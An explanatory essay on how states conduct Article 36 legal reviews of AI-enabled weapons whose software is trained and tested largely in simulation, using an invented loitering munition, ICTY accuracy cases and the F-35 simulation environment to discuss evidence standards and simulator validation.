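# Legal weapons reviews for military AI trained and tested mainly in simulation

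## The duty to review new weapons, and why militaries test in simulation

In a legal review of a weapon, a state decides, before fielding it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty to conduct these reviews comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Reviews rely partly on tests. For an artillery shell, a reviewer can look at firing results that show how widely the rounds scatter and how far the fragments fly. A weapon that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to find its own targets is harder to test this way, because the reviewer needs to know how its software responds to a great many different scenes. For many such weapons, developers produce most of those scenes on a computer, so the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give results that come largely from simulation.

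### What Article 36 requires

Sweden and the United States had both set up formal weapons reviews by 1974, before the Protocol existed, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) handbook, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006). When governments drafted the Protocol, some wanted an international body to assess new weapons, but the proposal found little support, Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Article 36 instead leaves each state to review its own weapons.

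When a state party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by "any other rule of international law applicable" to that state. A weapon is new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if the design is old, and some modifications make it new again. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sets the threshold at a material change. On that view, reducing an AI-enabled drone's weight to save fuel requires no second review, but a review is necessary if engineers modify cyber software that only defends its own network so that it can pursue an enemy elsewhere.

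Because of the phrase "some or all circumstances", a review involves more than checking a list of banned weapons. Poison is unlawful however an army uses it, but the lawfulness of most weapons depends on how and where they are used. A bomb with a wide destructive radius, for example, may be lawful against tanks in open desert but unlawful against the same tanks in a town. The reviewer therefore judges a weapon by its expected use, meaning how and where the military intends to use it. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand quotes, a state need not "foresee or analyse all possible misuses of a weapon", since soldiers can misuse almost anything.

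Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are parties to the Protocol, but only a small minority of them have a known review procedure. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano report in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that scholars disagree on whether customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties, contains the same duty. The United States and Israel are not parties but still review their weapons, and the United States describes its reviews as policy.

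A state must review the weapons it buys as well as those it makes. When it buys a weapon, it must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. This is difficult with AI because the company that built the system may hold most of the performance data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can hinder sharing it.

Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review. Of the six states whose written procedures Lawand had in 2006, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States gave the task to a senior military lawyer who consults experts. The reviewer need not be an engineer but, in Buchan's account, does need enough technical understanding to follow the training process, the test results and any computer modelling. Lawand recommends that the reviewing authority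 also have the power to order further tests, which matters a good deal when there is little information about a weapon.

A state that develops a weapon should review it at the concept stage, again as prototypes are tested, and in any case before signing a production contract. A state that buys a weapon should finish its review before signing the purchase agreement. Starting early saves money because developing a weapon that turns out to be unlawful is expensive. Later reviews are needed because designs and intended uses change during development. The state should also review the weapon again if new evidence about its performance emerges, even after it enters service.

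A review can end in approval, approval with restrictions, or refusal. If the reviewer finds that the law prohibits the weapon outright, Lawand holds that development or purchase must stop. If the reviewer approves it with restrictions, the military writes them into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. The reviewer can also withhold approval until the developer changes the design. Test results can be the basis for restrictions. In Buchan's example, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the first set of conditions. Approval is legal advice and does not oblige anyone to buy the weapon. The officials who make the final decision also weigh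 cost, tactics and policy.

Some software needs review even though it fires nothing. Lawyers commonly define a "means of warfare" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but bears directly on a force's offensive capability. Militaries now use AI decision-support systems, which the Stockholm institute SIPRI describes as tools that provide information to assist military decisions, including those about targets. Buchan argues that Lavender, which Israel has used to mark suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as possible targets, is a means of warfare even though humans make the final decision. A program that only maps terrain is not a means of warfare. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare as such, so whether software needs review there depends on whether it forms part of the weapon.

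### How a machine-learning system is trained and tested

Most of the AI at issue is machine learning. The programmer sets up a model, in effect a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, and a training program finds values for them, whereas in ordinary software the programmer writes the rules. To train a model to recognise vehicles, for example, engineers collect images and label each one as a tank, lorry or bus. The training program runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label. It repeats this process, often millions of times.

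To test the model, engineers freeze its numbers and run it on images not used in training. They need new images because a model can overfit, which means it performs well on its training data and poorly on anything else. They count how often the model misses a tank and how often it classifies something else as a tank. In a weapon, the second mistake can produce a wrong engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that is not a lawful target.

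Nobody writes down the rule such a model uses to tell a tank from a bus. The rule is spread across the model's numbers, and engineers often cannot reconstruct it. A reviewer who cannot inspect the rule depends heavily on test results. This makes Buchan uneasy, because a system may distinguish combatants from civilians very well in trials, yet without a technical explanation its success may be "more luck than judgement".

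### Three jobs for a simulator

A simulator is software that imitates a weapon, its sensors and its surroundings. It is used, among other things, to generate synthetic training data, which are images, signals or records made by software rather than recorded from the world. A graphics program with a three-dimensional model of a tank can render it from any angle, at dusk, in snow or half hidden behind a wall. Because the program placed the tank in the picture, it can also label the image, so people don't have to do this slow and expensive work by hand. Other methods train a second model on real photographs to produce new images with similar statistical properties.

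*Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes an experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory that shows why simulated data is attractive. An image classifier did badly when the camera was directly above a person, building or tank, and improved as the camera moved away and its angle became shallower. The researchers suspected that the training images were the cause, since people had taken them from the ground. The classifier needed more pictures from above, which a renderer can produce in any quantity.

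Developers can also use a simulator to train a system. Some systems learn by trial and error, a technique known as reinforcement learning, instead of from labelled examples. The designers define a reward, a score that rises when, for example, a simulated drone reaches its search area and falls when it hits a building. The model controls the drone, the simulator calculates what happens, and the training program adjusts the model to favour the actions that scored well. Training may take millions of attempts, and nearly all the early ones fail, so a real aircraft would soon be destroyed.

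The remaining use of simulation is as a test bench. After training, engineers run the finished system through simulated scenarios and count the outcomes. They can change one thing at a time, such as the light or the angle of approach, to find where performance drops. They can also repeat exactly the same attacks after a software update. This use bears most directly on a legal review because it yields an error rate. But that rate describes performance in simulation, and how far it holds elsewhere depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the field. Deng warns that sophisticated models often exploit small discrepancies between synthetic data and reality, so a gap too slight for a person to notice can still matter.

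### Why militaries rely on simulation

Often the recordings do not exist. An army may have thousands of photographs of its own tanks but very few of an adversary's newest one, and fewer still of that tank in mud or under camouflage netting. Military drones bring back images, but they fly to carry out missions rather than build data sets. Deng points out that pictures from a high-flying drone may be largely irrelevant to one that flies low. Existing images also frequently lack labels. In a survey of US defence personnel that Deng cites, only 13 per cent of those on active duty said their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

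Secrecy further limits the supply of real data, because governments do not readily share sensitive recordings, even with allies. The arms maker Thales (2026) promotes synthetic data as a way for developers to model such systems without risking operational security. It says software can change the setting of data from Britain to snow or desert. This is a supplier's claim, and it leaves open how closely the generated settings resemble real ones.

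Live trials, which use the real weapon or its real sensors in a physical setting, also have limits. Every flight costs money, and a drone that carries out its attack with a live warhead destroys itself. A weapon that goes wrong endangers the people on the range. No military can place real civilians among the targets to find out how often the weapon attacks them. Ranges are also small compared with the battlefields they represent, and few could hold an armoured brigade, heavy radio jamming and a town full of traffic at the same time.

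Even so, militaries may simulate poorly or test too little. In 2023, Deng described their use of synthetic data as still mostly experimental. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a campaign group's briefing for talks in Geneva, contends that militaries are adopting AI faster than they are testing it and that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". If that is right, the realistic alternative to a simulated test may sometimes be no test before combat, and rejecting all simulated evidence would not get a reviewer more live trials.

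### The example drone

The example drone is an invented weapon used here to illustrate the problem. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its software picks out armoured vehicles. The developer trained that software on 200,000 rendered images and 4,000 real ones, so about 98 per cent of the training images are synthetic.

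The developer then tested the finished drone. It made 20 wrong engagements in 100,000 simulated attacks, or one in every 5,000, and none in 60 live trials.

The drone's simulated error rate is low, and nothing in the live trials contradicts it. But nearly all of the evidence comes from simulation, and there were only 60 live trials. Article 36 requires the reviewer to reach a determination but does not specify how certain the reviewer must be. May the reviewer approve the drone on this record?

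## What a weapons review has to establish

Engineers can count the drone's hits and mistakes, but Article 36 refers to rules of law. Before the reviewer can decide whether to approve the drone, someone has to turn those rules into questions that engineers can answer with tests.

### From legal rules to questions of fact

The reviewer must check the drone against treaties that ban particular weapons and against the general ban on weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering. Both checks depend on the warhead and have little to do with the software. The software matters for the ban on indiscriminate weapons and for the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

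Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction". A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot aim it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The Case Matrix Network, which helps lawyers prove international crimes, lists difficulty in guiding a weapon accurately as one kind of evidence of this. For the example drone, the reviewer would need to know whether it can find an armoured vehicle and strike it rather than something nearby, and how far its blast and fragments reach. The 60 live trials without a wrong engagement suggest that the drone generally goes where its users intend.

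The duty of distinction applies to every attack, and it allows the attacker to target combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. The reviewer must therefore find out how often the drone attacks the wrong target, and in what conditions. The overall figure of one in 5,000 is a poor guide because it depends on what the simulated scenes contained. If buses and tractors appeared in only a few scenes, the drone had few chances to attack one by mistake. A better record would give the number of civilian vehicles the drone encountered and the number it attacked, with separate figures for dusk, snow and partial cover.

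An armoured vehicle is also not always a lawful target, because the law protects armoured ambulances and tank crews that have surrendered. Software that recognises only shapes could identify these vehicles correctly and still attack unlawfully, so the reviewer needs to know whether the test scenes included them and how the engineers scored the result. The same shot can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the attacker knows. In Buchan's example, a soldier fires into dense woodland after hearing a rustle. Her attack is probably indiscriminate if she has no other information, but probably not if intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from those trees. For the drone, the equivalent facts include what its operators know about the search area before launch.

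An attack on a real tank can still break the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The developer's count leaves out this harm, so it records a hit on a tank parked beside a full bus as a success. The reviewer would want to know whether the software detects people near the target, how it responds when it does, and who weighs the value of the target against the danger to them. Tests can measure detection and the effects of the blast, but not the military advantage, which depends on the battle.

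Precautions are the steps that an attacker must take, so far as feasible, to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The relevant facts about the drone include how long it may circle between launch and dive, whether an operator sees the target first, how late the operator can call off the attack, and what happens if the enemy jams the radio link or a bus pulls up in the last few seconds. Many of these are easy to measure in a live trial. One possible precaution Buchan mentions is waiting until fewer civilians are present. A loitering munition is well suited to this if someone or something can tell when the civilians have gone.

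### A narrow reading and a functional one

Lawyers disagree about how many of these questions belong in a weapons review. Damian Copeland, a colonel and lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, describes the traditional practice in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The reviewer decides whether the item needs a review, checks for a specific ban on it, applies the general bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects, and adds any limits from national policy. The review does not normally cover distinction, proportionality or precautions in particular attacks, because commanders and users are responsible for those. On this narrow reading, the reviewer asks only whether the weapon is unlawful by nature or somebody could use it lawfully.

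The example drone would pass easily. It has an obvious lawful use against tanks in open desert with no civilians nearby, and the trials suggest that it can recognise tanks. It would still pass if its error rate were ten times higher, at one in 500. A reviewer who takes the narrow view therefore needs only modest evidence about the software and can largely ignore the simulator.

Copeland proposes a further step, which he calls a functional review. The reviewer lists the software's tasks that the law of targeting regulates, then asks whether the software can perform each one lawfully where the military expects to use it. To answer this, the reviewer sets a standard of compliance for each task, obtains performance data, assesses the legal risk in each setting and decides how much human control is necessary. Engineers test the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and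 tactics. Copeland has since expanded the proposal into a book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Sanders and Copeland, uses a heavy machine gun to show how autonomy changes what a reviewer has to examine. When a soldier operates the gun, the reviewer presumes that the soldier will obey the law, and so does not examine the duty to spare an enemy who has surrendered. If engineers mount the same gun on a machine that defends itself autonomously, no soldier is at the trigger to obey the law, so the reviewer has to examine that duty in detail. Sanders and Copeland suggest recording the results in a matrix, with a line for each rule and entries for light, smoke, distance and terrain. The entries might show that an airborne weapon recognises a military objective to the required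 standard from 300 metres in clear air but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. They also cite a proposal to test the code first, then run virtual trials and finally physical ones.

On the functional reading, test evidence makes up most of the review. Suppose the reviewer of the example drone wants results for every combination of five kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain. Sixty live trials would provide only three for each of the 20 combinations. Nearly all the results would have to come from the simulator, so the reviewer would have to decide whether to trust it.

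Defenders of the narrow reading can point out that a peacetime reviewer cannot know who will be near a tank two years later. Buchan notes that commanders usually judge distinction, proportionality and precautions because they know the battlefield better. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin warned of a more practical problem, which is that assessing such systems takes significant technical and financial resources. This is a serious concern because so few states have any review procedure.

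Speed is a problem too. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and friendly sensors stopped recognising the tanks as military objectives. The friendly force might want to update its software within hours. A narrow reviewer would have little to reconsider, since the update doesn't change the warhead. A functional reviewer would have to decide whether the old test results still apply to software that now identifies tanks differently.

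The narrow reading fits poorly with the treaty's text. Article 36 covers use that would be unlawful in "some" circumstances under "any other rule of international law", and distinction is such a rule. Traditional reviewers have given the point some attention. Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, in a passage Buchan quotes, observe that reviewers of a mortar may recommend against firing it at targets close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. Buchan takes the middle position that reviewers cannot decide in advance whether each attack will be lawful, but must pay close attention to whether the weapon makes it harder for commanders to comply.

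The narrow reading also assumes that the commander can check what the reviewer leaves out. This is reasonable for a rifle, since a soldier can look at the target. But the commander who launches the example drone may never see the vehicle it chooses and cannot test its software in the field. If the reviewer does not examine how well the drone tells a tank from a bus, probably nobody with the necessary data will do so before combat.

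The functional reading is the more convincing of the two for a weapon that chooses its own targets, but even under that reading, no review can determine the military advantage of a future attack. The most a reviewer can establish about proportionality is therefore whether the drone leaves a person enough information and time to make the judgement. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty provision, goes further and argues that national reviews of any kind are an insufficient answer to autonomous weapons, although it welcomes efforts to improve them.

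### How certain the reviewer must be

If the reviewer accepts the functional reading and asks how often the drone attacks the wrong thing, Article 36 does not set an acceptable error rate. It also does not set a standard of proof, meaning how sure the reviewer must be that the drone stays within the rate the state has chosen. The two are easy to confuse. If a state decided to tolerate one wrong engagement in 1,000 attacks, the drone's simulated error rate would be a fifth of that limit, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether a simulated rate is good enough proof.

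The treaty also does not assign the burden of proof. Buchan places a "significant burden" on the technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewer that an AI-enabled system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions or refuse approval, so a gap in the evidence counts against approving the drone. This is sensible because the developer, not the reviewer, has the data, but it is Buchan's interpretation and not a rule in the Protocol.

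Sanders and Copeland think the reviewing state should choose the standard itself. They start from *Galić*, a Yugoslavia tribunal case about attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, in which the judges used "reasonable belief" to decide whether a person or object was a lawful target. A state might demand more of a machine, for ethical or policy reasons. But the *Galić* test is hard to apply to the drone, because it concerns a human being's belief about a particular target and the drone has no beliefs. The closest equivalent is the commander's belief that the drone will attack only lawful targets. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on the test evidence, so the state still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

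One way to fill the gap is to argue from the nature of the duty:

1. A review is a prediction, because the state makes it before anyone uses the weapon.
2. States must carry out their treaty obligations in good faith. A state that approves a weapon without real grounds for its prediction has not made a determination in good faith.
3. Grounds are good enough only if they would satisfy a reasonable person who knew what might follow from a mistake.
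4. What might follow varies with the number of civilians nearby, the power of the warhead, the number of attacks and the chance for a human to intervene.
5. A reviewer therefore needs more evidence for a more dangerous use.

The argument gives sensible results for the example drone. Even if the simulated error rate is exactly right, a force that makes 10,000 attacks should expect to attack the wrong target twice. Those targets might be abandoned lorries in empty desert, or buses in a town. The same evidence could therefore be enough to approve the drone for use in the desert but not in the town.

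Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, but a sceptical government could reject premise 3. It could argue that good faith concerns how honestly a state performs its duty and does not add a sliding scale of evidence that the drafters left out. An official who sincerely believed a thin test report would then have done what the treaty requires, which seems too lenient. People do not ordinarily accept a sincere belief as good faith if the believer avoided looking into something obviously important, such as whether civilians might die. A stronger objection is that "more evidence for more danger" is imprecise. It gives no number, so two honest reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same file, and outsiders would rarely find out because states usually keep their reviews secret.

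A government at war might add that delay is dangerous too, because soldiers without the drone may fall back on less accurate artillery. This risk can count among the likely consequences, but the government would still have to show that the drone is more accurate than the artillery.

### Accuracy figures in two war crimes cases

Judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) have had to decide what accuracy figures prove about whether an attack was lawful. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and injured at least 214. His defence argued that there were military targets in the city, including the Ministry of Defence. The trial judges held in 2007 that their presence was irrelevant because of the weapon he had chosen, the M-87 Orkan.

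The Orkan is an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. Each one fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, which scatter over about two hectares. The judgment gives the rocket's error at maximum range as "about 1,000m in any direction" and cites expert evidence that shots from 49 kilometres fall within an ellipse of 972 by 1,032 metres. These figures agree only if the ellipse's dimensions are measured from its centre. If they are its full width and length, the error would be roughly 500 metres in any direction. The difference did not affect the outcome, because a rocket with either error is too inaccurate to target a ministry in a city centre.

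Martić's forces fired from between 47 and 51 kilometres away, at the limit of the rocket's range. The judges concluded that the Orkan was incapable of hitting specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance". They called it an indiscriminate weapon whose use in densely populated areas would cause severe casualties. Their reasoning combines the nature of the weapon with the way Martić's forces used it, which the narrow reading of Article 36 treats as separate matters. It also shows how inaccurate a weapon may have to be before judges call it indiscriminate. The Orkan could land hundreds of metres from its target and then scatter bomblets over two hectares, so the judges did not need to settle on an acceptable margin of error.

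A 200-metre margin was crucial in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose forces shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995. The trial judges treated every shell that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, and any that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison. On appeal, the ICTY (2012) examined how the trial judges had arrived at the 200-metre figure.

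Three witnesses had given figures for accuracy, and none of them had suggested 200 metres:

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155-millimetre gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal factors, and 18 to 60 m more for each external factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | 130-millimetre gun at 26 km | About 15 m along the axis and 70 to 75 m in distance |
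| Andrew Leslie, UN officer in Knin | 130-millimetre guns and rocket launchers | Within 400 m would be acceptable for a first shot |

The appeal judges found that the trial judges had not explained how they got from this evidence to their margin. In the extracts in Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the appeal judges note that the guns stood between 3.5 and 12.5 kilometres farther from the towns than the gun in Konings's example, and that Konings had said accuracy falls with distance. The trial judges had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear whether he had allowed for factors such as wind, but they had not used those factors to justify their own margin either. They also applied the margin to Obrovac without establishing what artillery had fired on the town or from how far away.

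All five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre standard. They overturned the convictions by three votes to two. The majority held that no reasonable trial court could have found the shelling unlawful beyond reasonable doubt, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal. Judge Carmel Agius, who dissented, saw a contradiction in the majority's reasoning. He wrote that they thought Croatian gunners might have aimed at and hit a moving police car, but gave the same gunners the benefit of the doubt when shells missed fixed targets by hundreds of metres.

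The choice of margin greatly changed what the shelling appeared to show. By the defence's figures, reported in tportal's *Gotovina defence*, 95 per cent of at least 1,205 shells met the 200-metre standard, so about 60 did not. With a 400-metre margin, only 13 shells were suspect. A weapons reviewer who says that one wrong engagement in 1,000 is acceptable, but cannot explain why, has made the same kind of mistake as the trial judges. The figure in Konings's evidence for a gun at 14.5 kilometres did not establish the accuracy of different guns at 26 kilometres. Similarly, the drone's error rate in a simulator does not establish its error rate in the field unless somebody can show how the two are related.

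Criminal trials are only a partial guide to weapons reviews. In *Gotovina* the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so missing evidence helped the accused. A weapons review has no accused, and there is no reason for missing evidence to help the weapon. The test for criminal orders that the ICTY (2008) confirmed in Martić's appeal calls for the same caution. Under that test, a person who orders an act is guilty if aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will result, while knowledge of a slight risk is not enough. The test exists to decide whether an individual deserves punishment. It was not designed to decide whether a state can accept a risk that sounds slight, such as one in 5,000, when it is about to approve thousands of attacks by the same software.

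### Whether human error is a fair comparison

The human error rate is an obvious candidate for a reviewer who needs an acceptable rate and a justification for it. Soldiers misidentify targets, and the law does not demand that they never make a mistake. If the drone makes fewer wrong engagements than the troops who would otherwise attack the same tanks, rejecting it could lead to more civilian deaths. Sanders and Copeland accept that autonomous weapons may be more accurate and reduce harm to people who are not fighting.

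A measured rate of human error is hard to find. Neither Sanders and Copeland nor Buchan offers one, and a single rate for all soldiers would be of little use anyway, because a gunner looking through a thermal sight has a different task from a pilot at high altitude or an artillery crew firing at map coordinates. The fair comparison is with whatever the military would use instead of the drone, in the same conditions and against the same targets.

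The average human error rate also includes both lawful and unlawful mistakes. A soldier who checks carefully and still mistakes a lorry for a troop carrier may have broken no rule, since the belief was reasonable, but one who fires without looking has probably broken the law, even if the bullet hits an enemy. If a state sets the drone's permitted error rate at the human average, it allows the drone some mistakes that soldiers should never have made.

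Software can also repeat the same error across a whole force. Soldiers differ in training and eyesight, so they make different mistakes, but every copy of the drone runs the same program. If one drone mistakes a certain model of bus for a troop carrier at dusk, the others probably will too until somebody notices and changes the software. Two forces with the same average error rate could therefore cause very different amounts of harm on a particular evening.

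Human performance is more useful as a benchmark if the reviewer measures it directly. Trained operators could judge the same sensor images as the drone in the same amount of time, and engineers could compare the results scene by scene. If the operators did clearly better, a commander would struggle to defend relying on the drone without an operator's check. If the drone did better, the reviewer would have a good argument for approval, but would still need to examine which mistakes remained and whether the advantage would hold outside the simulator.

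## When a simulator can be trusted for a given purpose

The example drone's error rate of one in 5,000 is only as reliable as the simulator that produced it. Engineers check simulators in established stages called verification, validation and accreditation. A legal reviewer does not have to run these checks but should ask for the records, which show what somebody has checked and what is guesswork.

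### Verification, validation and accreditation

Deciding whether to trust a simulator begins with a written purpose. For the drone, the purpose might be to estimate how often the software attacks a civilian vehicle in open country by day. The purpose determines what the simulator has to represent, in this case vehicles, ground, daylight and the drone's camera, and the engineers turn those requirements into a specification.

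In verification, engineers check that they built the simulator as specified. They look for programming mistakes, often by setting a problem with a known answer. An object dropped from 500 metres without air resistance takes about 10.1 seconds to land, so if the simulated object takes 12, there is a mistake in the code. They also estimate numerical errors, such as those caused by moving time forward in small steps. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a drone diving at 50 metres a second moves half a metre per step, so the engineers shorten the steps and see whether the point of impact changes. Then they vary inputs such as wind and haze to find out which affect the results most.

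A simulator can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the world if its specification is wrong. For example, if the specification describes every tractor as clean and green, every simulated tractor will be too, even though not all real ones are.

Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The engineers choose something to measure, such as the distance at which the software first recognises a tank, and decide how closely the simulated and real figures must agree. They fly the drone past a real tank, recreate the flight in the simulator with the same light, height and weather, and compare the two distances. They should set the tolerance before they see the results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever they get. They also need new flights for the comparison, because engineers commonly adjust a simulator's settings until it reproduces a set of recordings, and its agreement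 with those same recordings then proves little.

In accreditation, an official weighs this evidence and decides whether engineers may use the simulator for the stated purpose. The official can approve the simulator despite known defects, restrict its use or refuse accreditation. An accreditation for the drone's simulator might cover daytime attacks on open ground and exclude towns and snow. A legal reviewer who relied on simulated results from a town would then be using results that the accreditation doesn't cover.

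### Why the purpose matters

The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They define validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool". To call a simulator "valid" without naming a use is therefore to leave the claim unfinished. Each question that a reviewer asks about the drone needs its own evidence:

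| Question about the drone | What the simulator must get right | Physical evidence for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does it dive where it aims? | Aerodynamics, wind, motor | Flight logs |
| Can it tell a tank from a tractor? | How both look to its camera in each light and weather | Recordings of real vehicles from the same camera |
| Can the operator call off an attack in time? | Delays and losses on the radio link | Timed trials with the real radio |
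| How far do fragments fly? | Warhead, ground and target | Test detonations |

A team could check a drone simulator's flight model against hundreds of flight logs while drawing every vehicle on the ground as a grey box. This simplification would be sensible because the boxes do not affect how the drone flies. It would become a problem if somebody later replaced the boxes with pictures of tanks and tractors, and everyone assumed that the pictures were as reliable as the simulated flight paths.

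The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows the danger of using a model outside the range of its test data. After a piece of foam struck the shuttle during its launch in January 2003, engineers used a program called Crater to help estimate the damage. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew. Accident investigators later found that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in Crater's test data. NASA then wrote a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, first issued in 2008. Engineers use it to score a model's credibility on eight factors, including its validation, the quality of its input data and the qualifications of the people who use it. The civil vehicle rules use many of the same factors.

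### Why realistic pictures are not enough

People and image-recognition software do not respond to the same things in a picture. A simulated video with realistic dust, shadows and leaves can look perfect to a reviewer but lack the grain and blur of the drone's real camera. A crude grey image from a simulated heat sensor might be more useful, if the temperatures in it are right.

Simulated signals are often too clean. GTRI, a research institute, compared flight recordings with simulator output for the US Navy and describes the simulator's data as less noisy. Noise can make a target harder to recognise, so a system that works on clean signals may do worse on real ones.

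A better test of the pictures is to show the drone's software real photographs and rendered copies of the same scenes, then compare its answers pair by pair, because totals alone can mislead. Suppose the software recognises 95 of 100 tanks in the photographs and 95 in the copies. If it misses the same five in both, the simulator seems to reproduce what makes a tank hard to see. If it misses a different five in the copies, the matching totals are partly luck, and the simulator is a poor guide to when the drone will fail.

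### Testing in the simulator that trained the system

Simulated attacks are a much weaker test of the drone if the developer runs them in the same simulator that rendered its synthetic training images. Developers have a reason to reuse the simulator, since they have already paid for it.

If a simulator's artists put mud on the tanks but not on the tractors, the software may learn during training that a muddy vehicle is a tank. It could then mistake a muddy tractor on a real farm for a tank. Testing on new images, the usual guard against overfitting, does not reveal this problem if the images come from the same simulator, because the tractors in them are clean too.

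The effect on the error rate can be large. Suppose that 2 per cent of real attacks take place near a muddy tractor, and that the drone picks the tractor in 5 per cent of those. This adds one wrong engagement per 1,000 attacks. If the simulated rate is right for all the other attacks, the true overall rate is about one in 840, six times the rate in the simulator. Running ten million simulated attacks instead of 100,000 would not help, because the result would still be about one in 5,000. The 60 live trials would probably not have revealed the problem either, since on average only about one of them would have taken place near a muddy tractor.

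Even a simulator that has been properly validated for testing software trained on real photographs may not be good enough to test software trained on its own output. If the simulator had no important errors, training and testing could not share any. But engineers can compare only the features they think of, whereas training can pick up any regularity in the images. Deng's warning about models that exploit small discrepancies applies here.

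The best remedy is to keep some real recordings out of training and use them only for testing. The developer of the example drone put all 4,000 of its real images into training, so it would need new ones for testing. Another remedy is to repeat the test in a simulator that a different team built. The reviewer should then ask whether both teams bought their 3D tractor models from the same supplier, because if they did, the two simulators may contain the same mistake.

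Tests in the original simulator are still useful for finding faults. If the drone fails even in scenes like those it trained on, the developer has a fault to fix in either the drone or the simulator. But a good score in that simulator is weak evidence that the drone will perform well in the field.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The main precedent for using simulation in the final tests of a major weapon is the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), which the US military built for the F-35 fighter. A pilot flies the F-35 and decides when to fire, so it is not an AI weapon. AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre, describes the JSE as a set of networked simulators. In it, pilots fight simulated enemies, and a digital model called "F-35 In-A-Box" represents the aircraft.

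Testers turned to simulation because they could not reproduce the necessary combat conditions on open-air ranges. Smith (2018) reported in *Joint Simulation Environment*, a Navy briefing, that crews could not carry out a significant share of the operational test points there. The ranges had radar emulators for some surface-to-air missile systems but lacked the newest enemy equipment. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether such tests are adequate, therefore required trials in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) against modern threats at realistic densities.

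DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter in its annual report for 2021, lists 64 of these trials: 11 on defence against enemy aircraft, 22 on defence against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. According to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, they made up the final 42 per cent of the required mission trials. That implies about 150 mission trials in all, of which crews flew more than half in real aircraft.

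To validate the JSE, engineers compared it with flight test data, both part by part and as a whole. GTRI's analysts examined individual F-35 systems and the "sensor fusion" that combines their readings into one picture, and they reported discrepancies to the people preparing the accreditation. Flight data can show whether the simulated F-35 behaves like a real one. But if no test range has a particular enemy missile system, the model of that system has to be based on other evidence, presumably intelligence. The military most needed the simulator for threats like these, which were also the hardest to check. The developer of the example drone has the same difficulty with an enemy's newest tank.

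The work took far longer than planned. In 2015 the F-35 programme moved it from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to a government team, which expected to finish in 2017. DOT&E reported in its 2021 chapter that the schedule had since slipped by nearly a year every year because the team had underestimated how hard it would be to integrate and accredit something so complex. Three outside research organisations concluded that the project needed more money and staff. Lockheed Martin's laboratories were no substitute, since DOT&E found that they could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or enough targets.

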